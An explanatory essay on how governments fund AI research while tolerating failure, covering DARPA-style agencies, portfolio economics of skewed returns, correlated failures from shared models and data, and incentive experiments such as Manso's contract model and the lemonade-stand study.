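# Tolerating Failure in Public Investment in AI

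## What tolerating failure means when public money funds AI

Governments fund AI with very different expectations about failure. Suppose an official has $30 million for software that can pick out military vehicles in satellite photographs. The official could give ten research teams $3 million each, knowing that most may produce nothing usable, or could specify exactly what the software must do and pay a company with a good delivery record to build it. The second approach is conservative acquisition, which means buying to requirements fixed in advance, with a preference for proven suppliers and a low risk of failure. The first depends on failure tolerance, a funder's policy of not punishing people or programs merely because a project failed, since an official whose career would end if nine teams failed is unlikely to fund ten. Defenders of failure tolerance argue that returns to research are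 skewed, so one success can make up for many failures.

Most advocates of tolerating failure have in mind the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which President Eisenhower set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA's money helped to produce the internet, stealth aircraft and automated voice recognition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA also funded research into telepathy for espionage and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which a DARPA director called a "damn fool" project and ended before Congress could look into it. Admirers see failures like the elephant as part of what it took to get the internet. That is a claim about the combined result of DARPA's whole portfolio of projects, so a list of famous successes is weak evidence for it.

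### Three ways governments pay for AI

Research agencies such as DARPA pay outside teams in companies, universities and government laboratories. DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.322 billion. Two younger agencies copy its design. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works for the US intelligence agencies and concentrates on information and computing, according to Bonvillian in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*. In April 2026 it released five research programs focused on AI (IARPA, 2026). The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technology with about a tenth of DARPA's money. It is relevant to AI mainly because outsiders have been able to study it closely. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) surveyed the evidence in *Funding Breakthrough Research* and found only one quantitative analysis that used an ARPA agency's internal program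 data, and it concerned ARPA-E. They knew of only two academic researchers who had gained access to DARPA's archives, the historians of its machine intelligence effort of 1983 to 1993.

In these agencies, a program manager (at ARPA-E, a program director) makes most of the choices. This is a scientist or engineer who typically serves three to five years, designs a program and picks the teams. Agency leaders must approve the program. A DARPA manager may consult peer reviewers but need not, whereas managers at the National Science Foundation have to use review panels and largely follow their rankings. Each DARPA program begins with answers to eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which DARPA's *Structured for innovation* presents as the test of whether a risk is worth taking. The teams promise to prove that a concept works, but putting it into service is mostly left to others, and IARPA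 deploys nothing in the field itself. When a project fails, the manager can stop the payments and move the money to something more promising. The manager seldom suffers for the failure. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024), a largely critical study, points out that a failed long shot is unlikely to hurt a manager's career when the job offers no promotion inside the agency.

Government venture capital puts public money into young companies. The main American example is In-Q-Tel, an independent nonprofit that began in 1999 with the CIA as its first partner and now works for many US agencies, as well as British and Australian intelligence. Rubinson (2026), in *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, counts more than 850 investments up to April 2026. In-Q-Tel's staff choose companies based on what the agencies need. According to In-Q-Tel's *Who We Are*, a deal combines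 a paid work program to adapt the company's product for government use with an equity stake, usually a warrant (a right to buy shares later at an agreed price). The company thus promises a modified version of a product it also hopes to sell commercially.

In-Q-Tel invests in companies alongside private venture capitalists and does not take control. If a company fails, In-Q-Tel can lose its stake and the agencies can lose a supplier, but private investors share the loss. Rubinson writes that In-Q-Tel is accountable for its effect on agencies' missions, though financial return still matters because of its co-investors. A company may fail commercially after an agency has made good use of its product, or make money without any agency adopting it. Keyhole, a mapping company in which In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, did well both commercially and in serving an agency's mission. Fortune (2025) reports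 that, according to In-Q-Tel, a Pentagon mapping agency was using Keyhole's technology to support troops in Iraq within weeks, and the product became Google Earth two years later.

Ordinary acquisition starts from a requirement. For weapons and other military technology, the Congressional Research Service defines formal requirements as detailed operational capabilities and technical specifications that the purchase must meet. The organization that needs the system typically sets them, purchasing officials choose a supplier under the government's procurement regulations, and the supplier promises to deliver what was specified. If the system falls short, the supplier has broken that promise, whatever anyone learned from building it. The buyer can usually refuse the system, demand corrections or end the contract, but has no other teams to turn to. Some companies are also unwilling or unable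 to work under the procurement regulations. In 1989 Congress gave DARPA the power to make "other transactions", which are agreements outside those regulations, and later extended that power across the Defense Department, largely to reach such companies. Current Pentagon reforms push in the same direction. The Pentagon uses all three ways of paying for AI.

### What failed, and at what level

A project is one team's work under one award. A program, as ARPA-E uses the term, is a single funding call on a narrow problem and all the projects that answer it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) distinguishes this from the usage elsewhere in the Department of Energy, where a program can run indefinitely with permanent staff. If four of the ten teams in the satellite example cannot reach the required accuracy, four projects have failed but the program may still be doing very well,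 whereas if none of the ten can, the program has failed too. DARPA's Launch Challenge, a contest for rapid rocket launches, failed as a program in this way. Three teams qualified for the final event, only one competed, a fault in its rocket's guidance system stopped the launch, and in 2020 DARPA closed the contest without a winner.

Failure of a whole portfolio is much harder to see. It would mean that all of a funder's programs together returned less than the money could have earned elsewhere, and nobody can establish that until the rare large successes have had time to appear. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the frequency of one-in-a-thousand ideas within a legislature's budget cycle. In 2017, eight years after ARPA-E's first awards, the American Institute of Physics reported that the agency had ended some projects and that none of its projects had yet proved transformative.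 A healthy portfolio that young would be about as likely to show this result as a poor one.

The size of an investment also affects how much failure an official will accept. Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, said of an $80 million gamble, as opposed to a $10 million one, that "you'd like it to work."

Projects can also fail technically or fail to be adopted. In a technical failure, the technology does not work. IARPA once funded a program to develop full-color 3D displays that several people could view at once without special lenses. Trajectory's *Success and Failure* (2016) records that the goals proved too ambitious and the program ended early. In an adoption failure, the technology works but nobody uses it, as when the vehicle-finding software meets its accuracy target but the analysts keep using their old tools. Adoption can also fail for reasons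 that have little to do with performance. DARPA's Total Information Awareness program set out to search a huge database for signs of terrorist plots. Members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected to the threat to privacy, and in 2003 Congress restricted the program's funding.

Failure in operation happens after people have come to rely on a system. For example, the vehicle finder might label a school bus as a missile launcher, and someone might act on the label. The usual argument for tolerating failure does not apply here, because it depends on the loss falling mainly on the funder, who chose the risk and can limit it by ending the award. A failure in operation can harm people who did not choose the risk. An agency can therefore welcome technical failure in its laboratories and still demand very high reliability from any system put into use.

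### What tolerance does not excuse

Officials at these agencies tolerate failure only under certain conditions. IARPA accepts a failure if it does not result from a lack of technical or programmatic integrity and the team fully documents the results. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that the agency was proud of its failures and recorded them, assuming they were "the product of ambition, not mismanagement". He also wanted the share of IARPA's work that passed successfully to the intelligence agencies to fall from about 70 percent to 50 percent, because he thought a higher rate meant that the problems were too easy. That reasoning is reasonable, but a funder could also reach 50 percent by choosing bad projects. The conditions about integrity and records matter because the same failure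 rate can result from ambitious projects or bad ones.

DARPA is less attached to records than IARPA. In an account of its own culture, DARPA (2016) argues that long institutional memory can do harm because veterans cite old failures as proof that something is impossible, even after new tools have made it feasible. Stealth aircraft, for example, became practical only once new radar-absorbing materials and computer-aided flight controls existed. DARPA also argues that hiring people who don't know about past failures sometimes makes a breakthrough possible. But newcomers may also fund ideas again that still don't work, and both Yerger and the Congressional Research Service report this worry about DARPA's turnover of roughly a quarter of its managers each year. A written record of why a project failed would help with both problems, because newcomers could check whether the obstacle was still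 there.

Agencies that tolerate failure can still hold high standards. ARPA-E's first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 concept papers, from which the agency invited 334 full applications and chose 37. Its program directors also set hard targets. For a 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid, ARPA-E would consider only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below the cost of storage at the time. Stefanie Tompkins, who ran DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, said the agency does not accept failure caused by sloppiness or laziness.

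In these agencies, tolerating failure also depends on stopping projects early. Congress made ARPA-E's director responsible for ending programs that are not achieving their goals, and program directors recommend which projects to cut. DARPA managers set milestones before work begins. When further results no longer justify the expense, the agency cuts the contract back to the work already done plus a final report. In 2015, DARPA gave up on a vehicle that was meant to launch small satellites after an ordinary aircraft carried it to high altitude. Tests had shown that the fuel was dangerously volatile, and commercial launch companies were bringing down their own costs.

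DARPA does not blame its program managers when a project fails. Both test flights of its HTV-2, an unmanned glider meant to fly at twenty times the speed of sound, ended about nine minutes into a planned thirty. DARPA still named the man in charge its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. Much of this evidence comes from the agencies' descriptions of themselves, so it is a better guide to their policy than to how consistently they follow it.

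### The ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues reduce the common practice of DARPA and ARPA-E to four elements, which together define the ARPA model.

Organizational flexibility means that an agency is independent of its parent department, has a flat structure, can hire outside civil service rules for fixed terms, and can choose among contract types. Bottom-up program design means that program managers find the problem themselves. At ARPA-E, a program director may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term consulting researchers and refining a proposal before the agency's leaders accept it, so a director typically creates only one program. Discretion in project selection lets the manager overrule reviewers. Active project management means that, after the award, the manager receives quarterly progress reports and can change milestones, budgets and deadlines or cancel the work.

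The authors suspect that these elements work only together. A manager free to choose projects that reviewers dislike needs the power to end them when the reviewers prove right. They add that nobody had yet tested such interactions in research funding.

The ARPA model gives program managers the freedom to explore and to be wrong. Research teams have less freedom than most grant-holders, since they work to milestones and can lose their funding. The managers' freedom creates an accountability problem, because a manager who leaves after three years may never answer for a program's results except through reputation among colleagues.

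DARPA has not always followed the model so closely. In the 1960s and 1990s, its managers relied on broad calls for ideas and on backing the right people. Strict "go/no-go" reviews became prominent under two directors, in 1975–77 and 2001–08. DARPA's most famous success, the forerunner of the internet, dates from the 1960s, so it is poor evidence for the strict milestones that DARPA's imitators have adopted.

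Azoulay and colleagues recommend the model only under certain conditions. The field needs a clear mission with measurable goals, which in their view may rule out a goal like "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". The technology should be at the start of its S-curve, the typical path on which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as research effort accumulates. There should also be frictions that keep private firms from developing the technology or bringing it to market, such as high capital costs in energy or secrecy rules that can stop a defense supplier from selling its product elsewhere.

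Only some AI work meets these conditions. Software that must learn from classified images has a measurable goal, and secrecy restricts its market. The technology behind commercial chatbots is no longer young and has no shortage of private money, so the case for publicly funding ten risky attempts at a slightly better one is weak.

Even where the model fits, that doesn't show it works. Azoulay and colleagues call empirical evaluation of its successes and failures "elusive". This leaves open whether a funder that tolerates failure gets better results than one that spends the same money on conservative acquisition, and how anyone outside the agency can tell whether a failed project was worth trying.

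## How a portfolio of mostly failing projects can pay

A set of projects that mostly fail can return more than a set that mostly succeed, if the rare successes are valuable enough. Suppose a funder can spend $100 million on either of two sets of ten projects, where each project costs $10 million. In the safe set, each project has a 90 percent chance of producing something worth $13 million. Each project's expected value is 0.9 × $13 million, or $11.7 million, so the set gains $17 million on average. In the risky set, each project has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $300 million and otherwise produces nothing. Each project's expected value is $15 million, so the set gains $50 million on average, about three times as much as the safe set.

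The safe set has about a 7 percent chance of losing money, and the loss would usually be $9 million. The risky set has a 60 percent chance of producing no winner (0.95 to the tenth power), in which case the funder loses the whole $100 million. That loss could end an official's career, even though the public would do better on average if every official chose the risky set.

The advantage of the risky set also depends heavily on the projects' success rate, which must reach 3.3 percent for the set to break even. If the funder expects a rate of 5 percent but the true rate is 3 percent, the set loses $10 million on average. Nobody can judge the chances of a new technology that precisely. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes records from a large and successful American venture capital firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested.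 The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was only 0.1.

### How skewed the returns are

The risky set needs winners worth thirty times what they cost. Winners on that scale exist, and a few of them account for much of the value of innovation. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examines eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable tenth held between 48 and 93 percent of the total value. Returns are skewed when a few projects produce most of the value and most produce little or none. *Uncertainty and the Size Distribution of Rewards from Innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives the figures for each kind of innovation.

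| Innovations | Number in sample | Share of value in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs sold in the US, 1970s | 98 | 55% |
| New drugs sold in the US, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% |
| Venture capital investments (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| High-technology companies after selling shares to the public | 110 | 62% |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% |
| German patents on inventions from Germany | 772 | 88% |
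| German patents on inventions from the US | 222 | 81–85% |
| Patents licensed by six universities | 350–466 | 91.5–93% |

Frequent failure alone does not produce this pattern. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students had found that research projects at 16 companies had, on average, a 57 percent chance of working technically. Those that worked had a 65 percent chance of reaching the market, and those that reached it had a 74 percent chance of earning an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27 percent. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with similar odds and gave every project the same potential profit. The top tenth of projects then earned only 24 percent of the profits, far below any figure in the table. Their best simulations needed potential profits that differed greatly between projects. A funder that backs unlikely projects with modest potential profits will have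 many failures and no large successes to make up for them.

These figures measure what inventions earned for their owners, and none of the samples consists of publicly funded AI projects. There is some reason to expect skewed returns in AI, because copying software costs little and one good method can spread to many uses. But a vehicle finder built for a single agency's classified photographs has one customer, so its potential value may be fairly low. For projects like that, the safe set could easily be the better choice.

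### Several routes to one goal

In the example, every winner adds its full $300 million, which is reasonable if the projects aim at different things. But a funder often wants one solution to one problem, and a second solution then adds little. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that paying several teams can still be worthwhile, because nobody knows beforehand which team will do best.

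Richard Nelson, an economist formerly at the RAND Corporation, showed in 1961 that a second team can even save money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) describes Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which test flights show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40 percent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor one, which has a 60 percent chance, needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is only 36 percent, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 51 months. A third prototype raises the expected cost to about $91 million but saves another four months, which is worth paying for if each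 month of delay costs the air force $1 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the possibility of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first proved poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost is about $80 million, lower than with any number of simultaneous prototypes, but the expected time rises to 66 months. Parallel teams therefore mainly save time, so they are most valuable when delay is expensive.

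*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier version of the analysis, gives three conditions that favor parallel projects: the technical advance sought is large, it is very uncertain which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI projects probably meet the last condition when teams adapt an existing model, but are much less likely to meet it when each team has to train its own large model.

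The effort to build the atomic bomb met the first two conditions. In May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing the bomb's fuel, and expected each to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but by November 1942 they had proved too difficult and officials cancelled the plant. If officials had backed only one method in 1941, they could easily have chosen centrifuges.

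The number of projects worth funding depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the first success among the same risky projects is worth $300 million and any further success is worth nothing. The first project adds an expected $15 million. Each further project adds less, because another may succeed anyway, and the ninth adds slightly less than the $10 million it costs. It is therefore worth funding eight projects for a $300 million prize, and 53 for a $3 billion prize.

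A funder that wants to be fairly sure of a success needs a minimum number of projects, which depends on their success rate. With a 5 percent success rate, it takes 59 independent projects to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With a 20 percent rate, it takes 14. For the 5 percent case, Scherer calculated the cheapest way to spread projects over six rounds if the funder stops after the first success. The rounds contain 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects, or 60 in all. Because the funder will probably succeed before the last round, it would pay for only about 23 projects on average. Staged funding, which releases each project's money in steps, can reduce the cost further. Even so, a funder that can afford only ten projects with a 5 percent success rate will probably have no successes.

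A program with many teams can also look safer than it is. In *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, Windham (2019) explains that DARPA funds several teams in one program for two reasons. In some programs, the teams try rival approaches so that the agency can learn which ones work. In others, each team builds a different part of the same system, such as the hardware or the software that runs on it. In this second kind of program, extra teams add risk. If a system needs ten parts and each team has a 90 percent chance of delivering its part, the system has only a 35 percent chance of being completed.

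### When projects fail together

These calculations treat rival projects as independent, meaning that one project's failure does not make another's more likely. With 60 independent risky projects, the chance of no winner is about 5 percent. Now suppose that all 60 rely on the same assumption, such as that satellite photographs contain enough detail to identify a camouflaged vehicle. The assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed.

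Each project still has a 5 percent chance of success overall, but the chance of no winner has risen from 5 percent to about 50 percent. The 60 projects will almost certainly include a winner if the assumption is true, but none can succeed if it is false, so funding another 600 of the same kind would make almost no difference. Dividing the 60 projects equally between two independent assumptions with the same odds helps much more, reducing the chance of no winner to 27 percent. With six assumptions, it falls to 9 percent.

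A portfolio can benefit even from an approach that looks less likely to work. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, distinguish a dead-end approach from a sound one carried out badly. In one of their examples, the first approach has a 50 percent chance of being sound and the second 40 percent, and a team using a sound approach succeeds half the time. If two teams both use the first approach, the chance of at least one success is 37.5 percent. If one of them switches to the second, that chance rises to 40 percent, although the average team's chance of success falls from 25 to 22.5 percent.

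A company with only one project has little reason to make that switch, since it wants the best odds for itself. Dasgupta and Maskin had already shown that rivals competing for a winner-takes-all prize choose projects that are too similar. Alzheimer's research may be an example. Nearly 40 percent of the drug projects that companies began between 1998 and 2008 relied on the hypothesis that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease. The three approved drugs that target it have had very modest benefits.

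Arora and colleagues also looked at 49,866 early drug projects from 1996 to 2023. Where companies tried a wider variety of biological targets, at least one project was more likely to reach human trials. The chance was more than 20 percentage points higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in variety, though they could not establish that variety was the cause. They also found that companies with a single project in a field were more likely than others to be the first to try a new target, which is a reason to be cautious about putting all research under a few large funders.

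A program manager who sees every proposal is in a good position to fund a variety of approaches. But a manager who judges each proposal separately and funds the ten that look best may end up with ten versions of the same idea.

### Shared models, data and suppliers

AI projects can end up depending on the same model or data without anyone planning it. Ten teams working on the vehicle finder might all start from one base model, a general-purpose model that developers train further for particular tasks. If that model is poor at recognizing small objects, all ten teams start with that weakness. They might also train on the same labeled photographs and learn the same mistakes from any wrong labels. Ten contracts with ten companies may then amount to only two or three independent attempts.

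The component-sharing hypothesis is the idea that models with common parts fail in similar ways, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that supports it. Some of the best evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that agreement is presumably because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A funder that lets every team use the best model available may therefore get less variety than the list of suppliers suggests.

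*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. That figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also much older than those in use today. Neither study measured whether whole projects fail together, and teams that add their own data and methods to a common model should be less alike than the models are.

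Evaluating every project with the same method can hide failures the projects share. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. A funder that used one model to grade all ten teams could therefore mistake an error they all made for ten successes.

A supplier can also withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 amid a supply chain dispute involving the company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access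 amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Losing access to a model could interrupt every project built on it, however different the projects were otherwise. Teams that could switch to another model might lose only some time.

Program managers can look for these weak points before making awards by asking each team which model, data and supplier it depends on, then counting how many projects would fail if one of them proved unusable. Some sharing is still useful. A common set of test photographs makes it easier to compare teams, and DARPA managers hold meetings where rival teams learn from one another. The danger is greatest when every team depends on something that nobody has yet shown to work.

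### Why averages stay unstable

A large portfolio normally makes the average return more predictable, but less so when returns are very skewed, because the average then depends on whether the portfolio includes one of the biggest winners. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. An investor who put $1,000 into each would have had about $535,000 by the end of 1995, 6.5 percent more than from investing in the NASDAQ index of American shares. But their search had missed one eligible company, Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have become about $130,000. Including it raises the portfolio's lead over the index to 31 percent.

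A Pareto curve, N = kV^(−a), can measure how quickly large values become rare. N is the number of projects worth at least V, k is a constant, and a smaller a means greater skew. Suppose a is 0.5 and 100 projects are worth at least $1 million. About 32 of them are worth at least $10 million, 10 at least $100 million and 3 at least $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in value leaves about a third as many projects, so the few most valuable projects account for most of the total value.

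When a is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average. A larger sample tends to include a larger winner, so the sample's average keeps jumping instead of settling. Scherer and colleagues found that a was below 1 among the most valuable innovations in every sample except the two of drugs. The real value of an innovation is finite, though, and a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fitted most of the full samples better. If that curve is very skewed, it can still take an enormous number of projects for the average result to settle near the curve's average.

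To illustrate this, Scherer drew 40 sets of 100 payoffs from a log-normal distribution. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest payoff in each set ranged from $58,000 to more than $1 million. Two agencies could therefore choose projects equally well and have very different records. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large number of projects cannot remove this uncertainty.

### What a high failure rate can show

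Bad projects can fail as often as ambitious ones, so a funder cannot point to its failures as proof that it takes good risks. Even when the failure rates differ, the difference can be too small to notice. In the example, a portfolio in which 95 percent of projects fail makes money, and one in which 97 percent fail loses money. An outsider would need results from roughly 500 independent projects to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

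Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a venture capital firm that lost money on nearly 60 percent of its investments and was still successful. They argue that failure is not necessarily bad as long as investors select and advance the best projects.

Scherer and Harhoff recommend judging a technology program mainly by its few big successes. That is better than counting failures, but a public funder would also have to show additionality, meaning that the successes would not have happened without its money. A single success can also be luck. Ten projects from the money-losing portfolio, where 3 percent of projects succeed, have a 26 percent chance of including at least one winner, compared with 40 percent for ten from the profitable portfolio.

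## How tolerance changes what researchers attempt

A funder can choose a varied portfolio and still get cautious work, because researchers make many of the choices inside a project. A team building the vehicle finder could adapt a detection method that already works fairly well, or try a new one that will probably do worse in its first tests. If the next payment depends on those tests, the team has good reason to adapt the old method. Advocates expect tolerance for failure to change that choice. The economist Gustavo Manso worked out when it should, and researchers have since looked for the effect in a laboratory, among biomedical scientists and among start-up companies.

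### A model with two periods

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a funder and a researcher who work together for two periods. In each period the researcher uses a known method, tries a new one or slacks off, and either succeeds or fails. Both know how often the known method succeeds but not how often the new one does, and trying the new one once gives them some evidence. The funder sees the results but not the method, so pay can depend only on the results.

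Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, and a new one has a 40 percent chance at first. If the new method succeeds, its chance of succeeding again rises to 80 percent. If it fails, its chance drops to about 13 percent, so the researcher should go back to the known method.

Using the known method twice gives 1.00 expected successes. Trying the new method first gives 0.4 in the first period. In the second, the researcher keeps the new method if it worked and returns to the known one if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.62, for a total of 1.02. The second period more than makes up for the weaker first. The gain is tiny, and it vanishes if the new method's initial chance of success is below about 38 percent. It grows when the researcher has more time to use what the first trial showed. Over ten periods, the same plan gives 5.98 expected successes, compared with 5 for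 the known method.

The funder then has to make this plan attractive to the researcher. The table shows the probability of each sequence of results if a researcher who slacks off succeeds a quarter of the time.

| Results | New method first | Known method twice | Slacking twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 32% | 25% | 6% |
| Success, then failure | 8% | 25% | 19% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% | 19% |
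| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% | 56% |

A researcher who sticks to the known method is three times as likely to succeed and then fail as one who tries the new method, so paying for that sequence would mainly reward playing safe. A failure followed by a success is slightly more likely when the researcher has tried the new method, and paying for it also gives someone who has just failed a reason to keep working.

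Manso's formulas put dollar amounts on this. Suppose each period of work costs the researcher $3,000 worth of effort with either method, and slacking costs nothing. The cheapest contract that makes the new method worth trying pays $20,000 for two successes, $12,000 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing otherwise, even for a success followed by a failure. On average, it pays $10,000 to a researcher who tries the new method first and $8,000 to one who uses the known method twice.

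A simple payment of $12,000 per success would also favor the new method, but only by $240, and it would cost the funder more. If the new method required effort worth even $200 more per period, the researcher would stick to the known one.

An early failure earns nothing by itself in this example, but Manso shows that the best contract sometimes pays for one, when failing early is especially strong evidence that the researcher tried something new. In his own numerical illustration, the new method has a 30 percent chance of success at first and a 70 percent chance after a success. With the same effort costs as before, the researcher would get $2,000 for an early failure and keep it even after failing again. But trying the new method gives 0.86 expected successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 for the known method. A funder would want the researcher to try the new method only if the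 knowledge stayed useful for longer or helped other teams.

The funder also has to promise the later pay in advance. If it sets pay one period at a time, no contract in the $3,000 example will get the researcher to try the new method. Paying for an early success encourages the researcher to use the known method, and paying for an early failure encourages slacking. A reward for later success would solve the problem, but once the first period is over, the funder has an incentive to offer less. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out, however, that such promises can keep money going to projects that should end.

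Dismissing people after a first failure discourages slacking, but it can also discourage new methods. A researcher who would lose the job after one failure can expect 0.72 successes from trying the new method first and 0.75 from using the known one. Manso concludes that a funder may do better to keep a researcher on even when dismissal would be cheaper at that point. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know when to drop a bad method.

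### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these predictions in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* by asking people to run a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants chose the location, the price, the lemonade's color, and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it required a different recipe and a lower price, so anyone who moved there without changing them would do worse.

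In the main comparison, the experimenters randomly assigned 144 participants to three pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage of 50 cents a period, and another received half the profits from all 20 periods. The third received half the profits from only the last ten periods, so its members lost nothing by failing early and still gained from succeeding later.

| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
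|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of later profits only | 82% | 80% | 111 francs |

(The experiment used its own currency, with 100 francs worth a dollar.)

The third group made the highest profits although its members received the lowest average pay. They spent about as long on each decision as the people who received a share of every period's profits, even though conventional theories of effort predict that they would slack off during the ten unpaid periods. Participants on a fixed wage could also fail without penalty, but they searched less carefully. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 in the third group, and 55 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 82 percent. Safety from punishment helped most when people also had something to gain from finding a better strategy.

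Ederer and Manso gave two more groups the third scheme, but the experiment would end after ten periods for anyone who had made less than 800 francs. In one of these groups, participants would receive a severance payment of $2.50 if the experiment ended early. Participants could reach the target by following the old manager's advice, and many did. The share of early choices away from the business district fell from 82 percent under the original third scheme to 47 percent in the group without severance and 59 percent in the group with it. Among participants who lasted all 20 periods, 45 percent of those without severance finished at the school, compared with 65 percent of those with it.

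Participants might have taken the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check, the experimenters showed 70 other people both profit-sharing schemes and had each roll a die to decide which one applied. The gap remained. 69 percent of those with a share of later profits finished at the school, compared with 39 percent of those with a share of all profits.

The stakes were small, with average earnings of $24 for about an hour, and the experimenters had made sure there was something better to find, which a public funder can't assume. A second experiment, with 30 people, is more informative about that problem. Participants had two periods to search for gold, on either a mountain that yielded it half the time or one that yielded it always or never. One try at the uncertain mountain would show which kind it was. When there was a 35 percent chance that it always yielded gold, 24 people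 tried it first if they received a share of only the second period's gold, compared with 9 if they received a share of all the gold. An employer's expected profit was also slightly higher under the second-period scheme, which tolerates early failure, at 91 against 87.

When the chance was only 5 percent, the tolerant scheme reduced expected profit from 76 to 59. Few people tried the uncertain mountain under either scheme, and when the first period was unpaid, 17 of the 30 did nothing in it. But low odds alone do not make tolerance a mistake. Gold from either mountain was worth the same in this game, whereas a public funder may back a 5 percent chance because success would be worth thirty times the cost. A tolerant contract does not remove the need for someone to judge whether the unlikely option is worth trying.

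### Scientists and start-up companies

Evidence from real research careers comes from scientists supported by two funders of American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and gave those it did not reappoint time to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, mostly paid for specific projects, with shorter review cycles and renewal rules that penalized failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's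 work changed.

HHMI appointment was associated with a 39 percent increase in papers published and a 96 percent increase in papers that reached the top 1 percent by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that, after adjustment for age, drew fewer citations than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers changed in ways that suggested a move into new subjects, although MIT News reports that the three economists acknowledged that keywords are an imperfect measure of creativity.

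Azoulay and his coauthors read the increase in flops as a sign of riskier work. The most obvious objection is that HHMI simply chose scientists who were about to do well, but then one would expect fewer flops, not more. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the number of flops rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The share in the top 1 percent, by contrast, rose by about 40 percent.

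Matching scientists on their past records cannot fully solve the selection problem, because HHMI's committees could also consider unpublished results or how a candidate talked about future plans. An effect of 96 percent is also surprisingly large, given that the comparison group consisted of prizewinners who already had substantial grants. Some of it may reflect selection, and some may reflect other benefits of an HHMI appointment, such as more money and the prestige that attracts good students. Because HHMI scientists received these benefits together with tolerance of failure, the study cannot establish how much the tolerance contributed.

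Terms that suit 73 of the country's most promising biologists may work less well for thousands of ordinary grant-holders, some of whom would use the freedom badly. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper's conclusion was not that the NIH should become another HHMI.

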